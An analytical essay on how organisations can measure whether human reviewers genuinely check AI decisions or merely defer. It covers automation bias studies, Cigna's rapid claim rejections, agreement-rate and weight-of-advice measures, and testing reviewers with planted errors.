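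A radiologist may examine an image carefully and still see it differently because of the suggestion, as the claims officer did with the discharge letter, so these studies don't show that the doctors stopped looking. In such a case the radiologist's judgment isn't independent, and a record of time spent on the image wouldn't reveal that.

It is uncertain how far the numbers apply to ordinary work. Doctors may be more careful with real patients than with test cases. But the suggestions in the German study were wrong 30% of the time after the first ten. A system in daily use might be wrong only once in a hundred cases, which would give its users far more reason to stop expecting mistakes.

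### Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim

Sometimes reviewers don't read the cases they decide. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) reported in ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* that Cigna, an American health insurer, used a system called PxDx to check whether the treatment on a claim was one the company accepted for the diagnosis. If it wasn't, the system passed the claim to a company doctor to reject. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 of these claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

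At that rate, the doctors spent about 100 hours on 300,000 claims. One doctor rejected roughly 60,000 claims in a single month, which would take about 20 hours. Former employees said the doctors signed off on the rejections in batches, without opening the patients' records.

Cigna replied that PxDx was a simple sorting tool and didn't use AI. It also said that the doctors reviewed claims after treatment, so a rejection didn't deny anyone care, and that the system helped to pay doctors faster. The patient could still end up with the bill. For human oversight, it hardly matters whether the proposal comes from a neural network or a list of codes. The doctors didn't give the claims their attention, but a check of credentials and permissions would have missed this, because they were qualified to judge the claims and had the authority to pay them.

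The case is unusually clear because no one can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. The speed doesn't show that the rejections were wrong, since the patients' policies may not have covered many of the treatments.

In recruitment, deference can affect some applicants and not others. In *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO reports that managers often seemed unlikely to look at the answers of low-scoring applicants. This suggested that most of the employers it examined were wrong to believe that, because a manager selected the candidates, their software only supported decisions. In one case study, a manager trained to review every score reads the "green" applications but only glances at the "red" ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though the same person reviewed the green applications properly. An average over all of the manager's decisions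 could hide this difference.

### Ben Green's objection

Such evidence led Ben Green, an American researcher on algorithms in government, to argue against relying on human oversight at all. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that require it. He first argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. They accept bad advice, reject good advice and can't reliably tell the two apart, so a rule that depends on them gives little protection.

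Green then argues that such a rule can do harm. An agency that wants to use a flawed algorithm can answer its critics by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. The official's presence makes the system look safer than it is, so the agency can use software that the public might otherwise have rejected. If something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the software can blame the official. The Dutch Data Protection Authority, citing a 2024 discussion with Green and another researcher, Ben Wagner, warns that human intervention can become a "band-aid" on an already broken process.

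Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to present evidence that the proposed oversight works before they rely on it. The public or its representatives would then review the plan.

People do sometimes catch the machine's mistakes. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where staff used a tool that scored the risk to each child. A technical fault caused the tool to display some wrong scores, and staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. They had also heard the call and could look up other records, so they didn't depend on the score. The finding therefore supports oversight by people who have their own information, which many reviewers lack.

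Another reply is that removing the human reviewer wouldn't necessarily remove the flawed system. UK law now allows most significant decisions to be fully automated, provided that the organisation informs the people affected and lets them contest the result. An organisation that gave up on weak human review might therefore keep the system and let its mistakes reach people unchecked, whereas even a reviewer who caught one error in five would help some of those people.

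Green's critics are right that weak review can be better than none. But that doesn't justify calling it strong, and people accept the system because they are told the review is strong. Green's demand for evidence beforehand that review works seems hard to reject, at least for decisions about benefits, policing or children. Gathering that evidence would be expensive for a small organisation, which might have to rely on tests by others who use the same software.

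### When deferring gives better decisions

The experiments above all measure the harm from bad advice. A reviewer who ignores good advice also causes harm, and this may be the bigger problem if the AI is much more accurate than the reviewer. The Dutch regulator also warns about this, calling it "algorithmic aversion".

Suppose an AI decides 97% of claims correctly, and a claims officer working alone would decide 90% correctly. Out of 1,000 claims, an officer who always defers will make 30 errors, and one who ignores the AI will make 100. An officer who checks each proposal will do something in between, or better than either, depending on two rates. If e is the share of the AI's proposals that are wrong, c the share of those errors that the officer catches, and w the share of correct proposals that the officer wrongly overturns, then checking reduces the number of errors only if

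c × e > w × (1 − e)

An officer who catches half of the AI's errors removes 15 of the 30, but mistakenly overturning about one in 65 of the 970 correct proposals would cancel that benefit. If the AI's accuracy improves to 99.5%, it makes only five errors. Catching half of them removes 2.5, and mistakenly overturning about one correct proposal in 400 would cancel the benefit. An officer who reviews just as well as before can therefore go from useful to harmful when the AI improves.

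Experiments suggest that this happens. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to help when people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI systems have improved greatly since then, so AI is probably better than people at many more tasks today.

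The calculation counts every error equally, which is often wrong. If refusing a valid claim does much more harm than paying an invalid one, an insurer could let the AI approve claims alone and have officers examine only the refusals. An officer who mistakenly overturned a few correct refusals would cost the insurer some money, but would also protect patients by overturning wrongful refusals, which do much more harm.

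It also assumes that someone knows the AI's error rate for the claims in question. The officer in the earlier example who approves dental claims unread has good reason to do so if the insurer has recently compared the AI's decisions on a good sample of those claims with careful human decisions. Not remembering a mistake is a much weaker reason, since someone who doesn't read the files won't notice many.

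Deferring to a system may not satisfy the law, even when there is good reason to trust it. Under the ICO's draft criteria, the dental decisions would count as solely automated because nobody considered the individual claims. The insurer could accept that classification and offer the safeguards for automated decisions instead. But health data has extra protection in the UK, so the insurer would probably need the patient's explicit consent or another specific legal ground. An employer who defers to an accurate system for sorting job applications would have more freedom, as long as the applications contained no data with this extra protection.

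### What is left for the reviewer

If the AI is usually right, a human reviewer adds little by repeating its work and is more useful for supplying information the AI doesn't have. The Dutch draft mentions a blank address field that an algorithm flags as suspicious but that belongs to someone with a protected address, and an enormous sum that results from a misplaced comma. To catch such errors, the reviewer has to look at the unusual files and be able to get information from outside the system, but doesn't have to be more accurate than the AI on ordinary files.

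Reviewers can also notice when a reliable system stops being reliable. If the insurer introduces a new referral form that the AI can't read, the AI will suddenly start returning refusals for valid claims. An officer who still opens some attachments could discover this within a day. If all the officers have learned to defer to the AI, the insurer may find out only when patients complain.

Some people want an explanation from someone who can change the decision. In *What are the ADM safeguards?*, the ICO uses "human intervention" for the review a person can request after an automated decision. It distinguishes this review from human involvement in the original decision, but says the review mustn't be a token one either. The reviewer may need to judge the case from scratch, because the person has already disputed the AI's judgment.

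These jobs require different evidence. An insurer that relies on officers to catch rare failures needs to know how often they catch them, which it could measure by planting errors. Whether the officers thought hard about every routine claim matters much less. But if an insurer tells patients a human decides each case, it has promised attention and independent judgment every time and must be able to show both.

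Long periods of justified deference may also weaken the skill a reviewer needs when the AI fails. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) reports signs of this at four Polish centres. Before the centres introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or the workload could explain some of the fall. If the AI caused it, a hospital can't assume that a doctor who was a capable reviewer when the system arrived will still be one a year later.

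## Why agreement with the AI does not reveal deference

An insurer can easily count how often its claims officers approve the AI's proposals unchanged, but an officer who defers on half of her files can have the same agreement rate as one who never defers. The agreement rate is the closest counterpart to move matching in chess, and a very high one looks suspicious for much the same reason.

### Two officers with the same agreement rate

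A simple model shows how this can happen. Every decision is either to approve or to reject. Let p be the share of the AI's proposals that are right, a the share of files the officer would decide correctly alone, and d the chance that the officer defers on a given file. An officer who defers always agrees with the AI. An officer who judges independently agrees if both are right, which has a probability of p × a, or if both are wrong, which has a probability of (1 − p) × (1 − a). With only two possible answers, two wrong ones must be the same. So

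agreement rate = d + (1 − d) × [p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − a)]

Two officers can agree with an AI equally often even if only one of them defers to it. In a hypothetical case, the AI is right on 98% of files. The first officer defers on half the files and judges the rest herself with 95% accuracy. She agrees with the AI on 93.2% of the files she judges herself, so her overall agreement rate is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.932 = 96.6%. The second officer never defers and is right on 98.5% of files, which also gives him an agreement rate of about 96.6%. Yet he catches 98.5% of the AI's errors, compared with only 47.5% for the first officer.

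Collecting more data would hardly help. The two rates differ by 0.04 percentage points, and each officer would have to decide about 1.6 million files before that gap reached two standard errors. Many other combinations also fit a rate of 96.6%:

| Accuracy alone | Chance of deferring | AI errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| 98.5% | 0% | 98.5% |
| 95% | 50% | 47.5% |
| 90% | 71% | 26% |
| 50% (guessing) | 93% | 3% |

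The agreement rate is more useful for detecting deference when the AI is less accurate. If the AI were right only 90% of the time, the officer who defers would agree with it on 93.0% of files and her colleague on 88.8%. About 370 files from each officer would be enough to detect the difference.

The model also assumes that officers and the AI make mistakes independently. In practice, they may both misjudge the same confusing files. If the colleague misjudged 1.5% of all files, and all of them were among the 2% that the AI gets wrong, he would agree with the AI 99.5% of the time and catch only a quarter of its errors, without ever deferring to it.

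The agreement rate also does not determine how good the final decisions are. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and whose advice people follow two-thirds of the time. Their final accuracy could range from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which advice they reject. The range is narrower for the insurer but still matters. An officer with a 96.6% agreement rate rejects 34 proposals in 1,000. If those include all 20 of the AI's errors, 14 final decisions are wrong, and if they include none, 54 are.

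### What chess has and review usually lacks

| | Chess | Review of AI outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | An engine far stronger than the player | Often only another person's opinion |
| Unaided baseline | A rating and millions of recorded games | Usually none once the AI is in use |
| Comparable decisions | Hundreds of moves, all on one scale | Files that differ in kind and difficulty |
| Honest state | The player hasn't seen the engine's move | The reviewer has seen the AI's answer |

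The AI's answers can't be used to check its own work, and experts may not agree on the correct answers. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) used X-rays of dogs, each labelled independently by 10 to 13 veterinary radiologists. Their agreement was only 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, although the researchers had deliberately favoured difficult images.

Sometimes a decision prevents anyone from learning whether it was right. If a judge sets bail and the defendant stays in jail, nobody finds out whether they would have committed a crime if released. An insurer that refuses a valid claim may never learn of the mistake unless the patient complains.

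*Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024) points out that without a person's own unaided decisions, a researcher can only assume that they decide like an average person. This could be very unfair to a good reviewer. If the insurer assumed that every officer would be right on 95% of files without the AI, it would conclude that the colleague who never defers to it defers half the time. He would be misjudged in the same way as the junior chess player whose official rating is too low.

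### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

The insurer can restore a baseline by asking officers to record a decision before they see the AI's proposal. In this design, which psychologists call a judge-advisor system, a person decides, receives advice and then gives a final answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how well people use AI advice and found that 20 used this design. However, 20 of the 22 relied on participants without relevant expertise.

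Fogliato and colleagues tested the design on 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays. Some saw the AI's answers together with the image. The others recorded provisional answers, then saw the AI's and could revise their own.

The radiologists who judged first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and they rarely revised their answers. When they disagreed with it, they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so those who saw its answers immediately did slightly better overall. Judging first gave the researchers a baseline, but it reduced the influence of good advice as well as bad.

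People may stick with their first answer for reasons other than confidence in it. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) suggests that experts may pay less attention to advice after putting effort into their own decision. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, warn that a person's first guess can become an anchor, just as the AI's answer can. An officer who ignores good advice for either reason may look more independent than one who reconsiders the file.

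Judging first didn't take the radiologists any longer, which surprised Fogliato and colleagues. Evidence from other tasks is mixed. In *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, Singh, Gunda and colleagues (2026) pooled studies of doctors looking for lung nodules on CT scans. Compared with working unaided, reading the scan first and then checking the AI's marks added about 78 seconds per case, while seeing the marks immediately saved about 11. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the plausible range for reading first ran from about 58 seconds saved to 213 seconds added. If the true figure is 78 seconds, 1,000 cases would take about 22 extra hours.

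*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared AI recommendations with hypothesis-driven support, which is meant to help people examine possible answers instead of giving them one. People decided faster with recommendations (28.9 seconds per decision, against 48.5), and overall accuracy didn't differ significantly. But people who received recommendations needed less evidence than a control group to give a positive answer, while the hypothesis-driven group didn't differ significantly from the controls. A company that measured only speed and accuracy would prefer the recommendations and miss their influence on people's judgment.

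Schoeffer and colleagues note that many workplaces have no step in which a person decides alone. An employer would have to add one, but could limit the extra work by requiring a first answer on only a sample of files.

### Blind second review and hidden advice

In a blind second review, another officer decides the same file without seeing the AI's proposal or the original officer's answer. Alternatively, the insurer can hide the proposal from the usual officer on randomly chosen files. Both designs show how often people agree with the AI when they can't see its answer. This rate replaces the square bracket in the agreement formula, which then gives

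d = (agreement with advice − agreement without advice) / (1 − agreement without advice)

The officer who defers half the time agrees with the AI on 96.6% of files when she sees its proposal and on 93.2% when she doesn't, so the formula gives 3.4 / 6.8, or 50%. Her colleague's agreement rate is the same in both conditions, so the formula gives zero. The insurer can calculate these figures without knowing which decisions were correct.

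Hiding the advice from the same officer gives a better estimate for that person than using a second reviewer, who may be more or less skilled. But the insurer would need about 220 files with hidden advice before a gap of 3.4 percentage points reached two standard errors. If it hid the advice on 5% of files, the officer would have to decide about 4,400 files.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed an experiment of this kind in Dane County, Wisconsin. A tool scored each arrested person's risk of missing court or committing a new crime, and recommended cash bail or release without a deposit. The researchers randomly withheld its output from the judge in about half of 1,891 cases. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases when it was hidden and 75.5% when it was visible.

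The formula gives the judge about a 19% chance of deferring, with a plausible range of roughly 6% to 32%. This probably overstates strict deference, because it includes cases where the judge read the score, reconsidered and found a good reason to change the decision. Someone who looked only at the 75.5% might have thought the tool had far more influence than it did. Seeing the recommendations didn't significantly improve the judge's accuracy.

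A person may respond differently to advice that appears only some of the time. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) models a judge who follows a score only after seeing it in more than a certain share of cases. If that share is 60%, an experiment that shows the score in half the cases will find no influence, but the judge will follow the score every time once the court uses it in every case. Raji and Liu demonstrated the problem with simulations based on the Wisconsin data, so it isn't clear how strong the effect is in real courts.

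Hiding the advice on only a few files would keep conditions closer to normal, but an officer will notice the missing proposal and may take more care. If the officer who defers half the time raised her accuracy from 95% to 98.5% on those files, her agreement rate without advice would rise to 96.6%, and the formula would wrongly put her deference rate at zero.

### Weight of advice

Deferring isn't all or nothing when the answer is a number, because a person can move part of the way towards the AI's answer. Researchers measure how far with the weight of advice:

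weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If an officer first estimates that a patient needs 10 physiotherapy sessions, the AI proposes 20 and the officer settles on 15, the weight is 5 / 10 = 0.5. Ignoring the advice gives 0, and fully adopting it gives 1.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that pathologists estimating the share of tumour cells in tissue images gave the AI's advice an average weight of 0.51. The AI influenced them more under time pressure. An average of about 0.5 could mean that people usually compromise, but it would also result if they adopted the advice completely half the time and ignored it otherwise.

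The measure is undefined when the first answer equals the advice, because the formula would divide by zero. The pathology study left such cases out, but they could make up most of the files for a careful officer with a good AI. For yes-or-no decisions, researchers instead use the switch fraction, which is how often people change their first answer to the AI's. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that these measures describe how much people rely on advice, not whether they should. In the physiotherapy example, the weight is 0.5 whether the patient needs 10 sessions or 20.

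### Measures of appropriate reliance

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, measure reliance with two rates that take correctness into account. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when their first answer was wrong and the AI's is right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their first answer when it was right and the AI's is wrong. Both rates leave out cases where the first answer matches the AI's, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment in those cases.

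Suppose an officer's first answer differs from the AI's on 20 files. The AI is right on 12 of them, and the officer switches to its answer on 9 of those 12, so relative AI reliance is 75%. The officer's first answer is right on the other 8, and the officer keeps it on 6, so relative self-reliance is also 75%. An officer who always switched would score 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance.

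Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI that was right on half of the chosen reviews. Without explanations of the advice, people switched to right advice 29.6% of the time (relative AI reliance) and kept their own answer against wrong advice 71.9% of the time (relative self-reliance). They therefore switched to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, almost as often as to right advice, and seem to have mostly kept their first answers whatever the AI proposed. Schemmer and colleagues instead took the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice quite well. When the AI highlighted the words that had influenced it, people switched to right advice 38.9% of the time and to wrong advice 30.5%, so they were somewhat better at telling the two apart.

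*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which a person chooses the AI's answer. It compares the person's results with those of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, and divides the shortfall into two parts. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases.

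Suppose an officer and the AI disagree on ten files, the AI is right on six, and the files contain enough information to tell which six. An ideal officer would get all ten right. An officer who always follows the AI gets six right, and the whole shortfall is reliance loss. Another officer follows the AI on six files, the ideal number, but the AI is wrong on two of them. That officer also gets six right, but the whole shortfall is discrimination loss. A warning to trust the AI less might help the officer who always follows it, but the other officer needs better ways to recognise its mistakes.

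Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment with law-school admission questions and found that people followed the AI slightly too often, but that this caused little of their loss. Most of it came from following the AI on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on predicting whether defendants would be rearrested, judging each case before seeing the AI's prediction brought people closer to the ideal reliance level but slightly increased their discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues' method requires the person's unaided answer and the correct answer to every case, and an estimate of how much an ideal decision-maker could learn from the files. It also covers only choices between the person's answer and the AI's, not compromises such as 15 sessions.

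Raees and Papangelis found little consensus among researchers on which measures to use. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists three possible signs that people rely on an AI too much:

- they accept its suggestions more often than it is right
- they accept wrong suggestions more often than right ones
- they give up right answers for wrong suggestions more often than they give up wrong answers for right ones.

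The officer who defers on half of her files shows none of these signs. Her agreement rate of 96.6% is below the AI's accuracy of 98%, and she approves 97.5% of its correct proposals but only 52.5% of its wrong ones. When her own answer differs from the AI's, she gives hers up half the time, whether hers is right or wrong. Even an officer who approves every file without reading it shows only the first sign.

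A combined score for appropriate reliance can also hide how often people override wrong advice, which matters most for oversight. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the combined score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without them, which isn't a significant difference. An employer who wants reviewers to catch the AI's errors should look at that rate separately.

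### Reviewers who disagree at random

If officers know that a high agreement rate attracts attention, they can lower it without reading anything. An officer who rejects 34 randomly chosen proposals in every 1,000 has an agreement rate of 96.6%, the same as the colleague who never defers. On average, 33 of the rejected proposals will be right and fewer than one will be wrong. About 53 final decisions will then be wrong, compared with 20 if the officer had approved everything. A target for disagreement could therefore make officers' records look better while making their decisions worse.

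Officers can manipulate the more elaborate measures too. An officer who never changes a first answer has a relative self-reliance of 100%, even if those answers are guesses.

An insurer would be harder to fool if it asked a trusted expert to check the rejected proposals. In the model, about 57% of the proposals that the careful colleague rejects are wrong, compared with 28% for the officer who defers half the time and 2% for the one who rejects at random. If the insurer knows the AI's accuracy, it can use the share of rejected proposals that are wrong to calculate how accurate an officer is when judging alone, and then use the agreement rate to estimate how often the officer defers.

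This calculation can still make a careful reviewer look deferential. If the careful colleague makes mistakes only on files that the AI also gets wrong, every proposal he rejects is wrong, and his agreement rate is 99.5%. The insurer would conclude that his own judgment is perfect and that he defers on three-quarters of his files, even though he reads every one.

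## Testing reviewers with planted errors

A planted error is a known mistake that an organisation puts among real items to see whether the reviewer catches it. The insurer could take a claim whose referral is in the attachments, change the AI's proposal from payment to "refuse: no referral", and put the file in an officer's queue. An officer who opens the attachments will reject the proposal, and one who defers to the AI will approve it. The insurer can run this test because it controls what its officers see, whereas chess organisers can't slip bad moves into a cheat's hidden engine.

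### From catches to a deference rate

Let A be the share of right proposals that an officer approves, and C the share of wrong ones that she catches. As in the earlier model of agreement, she defers on a share d of her files and judges the others correctly with probability a. She approves a right proposal if she defers or if she judges it correctly. She catches a wrong one only if she judges it correctly. So

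A = d + (1 − d) × a

C = (1 − d) × a

and subtracting the second line from the first leaves

d = A − C

The officer who defers on half of her files approves 97.5% of right proposals and catches 47.5% of wrong ones, so d is 50%. Her accuracy on the files she judges is C / (1 − d), or 95%.

Ten planted errors would usually distinguish her from the colleague who never defers, which agreement rates could hardly do. The colleague would have a 99% chance of catching at least nine, and she would have less than a 1% chance.

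| Officer | A | C | d = A − C | A + C − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never defers | 98.5% | 98.5% | 0% | 0.97 |
| Defers on half the files | 97.5% | 47.5% | 50% | 0.45 |
| Approves everything | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Rejects 3.4% at random | 96.6% | 3.4% | 93% | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0 |

The coin-tosser's deference rate is zero, which is correct in a way, since the coin tosses don't depend on the AI. The insurer should therefore also look at the last column, A + C − 1, which is zero for anyone whose decisions don't depend on what is in the file, however often they reject.

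The same subtraction, applied to the German mammography study, gives a deference rate of about 60% for the inexperienced radiologists, 57% for the moderately experienced and 37% for the very experienced. These rates also include radiologists who studied the image but let the suggestion sway them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls the study the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias.

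### How many errors to plant

If an officer's true catch rate is 47.5%, a test with 30 planted errors has a margin of error of about ±18 percentage points, so the measured rate could easily fall anywhere from 30% to 65%. The margin shrinks to about 10 points with 100 planted errors and to 5 points with nearly 400. The estimate of A adds very little uncertainty, because almost every ordinary file counts towards it. The insurer also doesn't have to know which ordinary proposals were right. It can use the officer's overall agreement rate of 96.6% in place of A, and the formula then gives 49% instead of 50%.

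If the insurer waited for the AI to make its own mistakes, an officer would have to decide about 1,500 files to see 30 of them at an error rate of 2%. Somebody would also have to check all 1,500 files carefully to find out which ones contained mistakes.

Companies that pay many people online to label images or text have long faced a similar problem. They mix in questions whose answers they already know and use the results to estimate how reliable each worker is. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of known-answer questions should be the square root of the number of labels a worker provides. By that rule, an officer who decides 900 files a month would get 30 test files. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) recommends between a few tens and a hundred known-answer questions,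 and warns that workers can game a test with too few. The correct answers should be known with certainty, and the questions should match the real work in format and distribution.

The insurer can't follow the advice about distribution. If its known-answer files matched the real ones, only 2% would contain an error, and a set of 30 would usually contain one or none. An officer who approved everything would score 98% on average. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018) reports that the biggest threat to this kind of check is tasks where one answer is far more common than the others. So the insurer has to plant errors more often than the AI makes them, which changes the work it is trying to measure. In a month of 900 files with 18 natural errors, 30 planted ones raise the share of wrong proposals from 2% to about 5%.

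### When wrong proposals are harder to judge

The formula assumes that an officer's own judgment is as accurate on wrong proposals as on right ones, which fails if she and the AI misjudge the same files. Suppose an officer never defers and is right on 98% of the files the AI gets right, but on only 60% of those it gets wrong. The formula would put her deference rate at 38%. Planting blatant errors makes the estimate too low, since an officer who skims every file might catch most of them and still miss the AI's real errors.

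People can miss planted errors even when they spend a long time looking and have no AI opinion to defer to. In OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), contractors spent a median of 50 minutes reviewing code that contained inserted bugs, but caught far fewer of them than AI critics did. The researchers attributed this mostly to the contractors writing short reviews, and to a lesser extent to gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of the task.

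Catch rates among doctors vary widely. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* reports that senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors planted in 200 radiology reports, and less senior doctors caught 80.0%. The radiology errors included spelling mistakes and confusions of left and right, which are probably easier to spot. Even on a single task, finding missing words, the catch rates of twelve radiologists ranged from 42% to 92%. One therefore cannot tell from a catch rate of 50% alone whether a doctor trusted the AI too much or was simply at the lower end of that range.

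Tests of AI reviewers also show that results depend on which errors are planted. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), nearly all the systems caught more of the errors planted in research papers as the errors became more blatant. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and the seven that no system caught were all omissions. People may not share this weakness, since Biro's physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, but an insurer that planted only false statements would not learn whether its own reviewers miss omissions.

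The insurer can test the assumption by hiding the proposal on a random selection of the planted files. If an officer decides a share u of these correctly, then C = (1 − d) × u, and

d = 1 − C / u

The officer who catches 60% of the planted errors and decides 60% of the same kind of file correctly when unaided now correctly gets a deference rate of zero. The insurer should still avoid very hard files, because they make the estimate much less precise. With 30 planted files that show a proposal and 30 that don't, the margin of error is about ±19 points for the officer who defers half the time and is 95% accurate alone. For the careful officer on the hard files, it's about ±41 points, so wide that the result is nearly useless.

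*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) ran a comparison like this with 29 developers, who reviewed small programs containing 48 planted issues in total. Each program came with no review, a review by GPT-4, or a review that listed every planted issue and was presented as automatic. The developers kept an average of 7.1 of GPT-4's 8.8 comments and nearly all of the comments in the complete review. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) sums up the evidence as showing that starting from an AI's review led developers to find more minor issues but no more of the serious ones. However, the researchers planted errors only in the code. To measure deference to the AI's review, they would also have had to plant false comments in it and count how many the developers kept.

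A planted error must also really be an error. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, only 71 of 126 attempts to delete a single fact completely from a doctor's note passed verification. If one in ten of the insurer's planted refusals was justified, perhaps because the policy excluded the treatment anyway, the colleague who never defers would rightly approve those refusals, and the formula would give him a deference rate of about 10%.

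### Threat image projection at airports

Airports have planted errors in screeners' daily work for a quarter of a century. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) describes how the US aviation agency introduced threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a gun or other threat to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The screener should report it as they would a real weapon. The software then reveals the test and records the response.

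Under EU rules, screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass an image test before they return to work. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) found an average hit rate of 88% at one European airport. The hit rate measures attention and skill rather than deference, because the machine doesn't propose an answer for the screener to accept.

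The 88% hit rate may also overstate how well screeners detect realistic threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the airport's test images, and about 34% looked unrealistic. Some weapons seemed to pass through a shoe or float at an odd angle, and others were where no attacker would put them, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. If screeners had caught all of these, they would have caught only 82% of the realistic ones. The problem was mostly with images of loose items in trays, 65% of which looked unrealistic, compared with 8% of images of bags.

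Officers at an insurer could just as easily recognize that an error was planted. If an employee writes the false proposals by hand, officers may notice that the wording isn't the AI's. Real mistakes that the AI made on earlier files would look more natural, but someone would first have to confirm that they were mistakes.

Riz à Porta and colleagues also calculated how often the airport's screeners had missed each stored weapon over a year. Each weapon had appeared 376 times on average, so these rates are fairly precise. An insurer with 50 officers could estimate a miss rate for each planted error by showing it to all of them. It could then compare officers on equally difficult sets of errors and drop the errors that everyone catches.

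### Why people miss rare errors

People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in Wolfe and colleagues' first experiment on the effect, misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Targets are even rarer in many real searches. Breast screening in North America, for example, finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

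People seem to miss rare targets partly because they stop searching sooner when they rarely find anything. They may also want stronger evidence before they report a target. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute the misses mainly to wandering attention. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tracked the eyes of 32 students who searched for a T or an O among similar letters. Without planted targets, the students missed 32% of the real ones. In a little over half of those misses they never looked at the target, and in the rest they looked straight at it but didn't report it.

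The effect is also hard to remove. Becker and colleagues list several remedies that failed in earlier research, including making people wait before they answer and showing them which parts of the image they hadn't looked at yet. Adding more reviewers may not help either. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51% of them. A majority vote of seven students missed slightly more, because a vote only corrects errors that most of the voters don't make.

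A claims officer who reads every file could therefore miss some of the AI's errors just because they are rare, and the formula would count those misses as deference.

### What planting does to the error rate

Planting makes errors more common, which should make people better at finding them. In the eye-tracking experiment, Becker and colleagues added planted targets, doubling the share of images with a target from 20% to 40%. The students then found 75.6% of the real targets, up from 68.0%, without significantly more false alarms. But in another of their experiments, students who saw only one of the two letters as a planted target got no better at finding the other. Similarly, officers who keep seeing planted refusals over missing referrals may learn to look for referrals but get no better at noticing that a claim belongs to the wrong patient.

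Epping and colleagues tested a similar idea on 290 users of DiagnosUs, an app on which people compete to label medical images. A third of the images had known answers, and users learned after each of these whether they had been right. The other two-thirds were the images to be labelled, and the share of these showing cancerous cells stayed at 20%. When 20% of the known-answer images were cancerous too, people missed roughly 35–40% of the cancerous cells in the rest. When the researchers increased the known-answer share to 50%, people missed fewer but raised more false alarms.

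Other results are mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies and that only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, though they again increased false alarms. In a simulated breast-screening task, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases was no better at revealing cancers than having two people screen the images.

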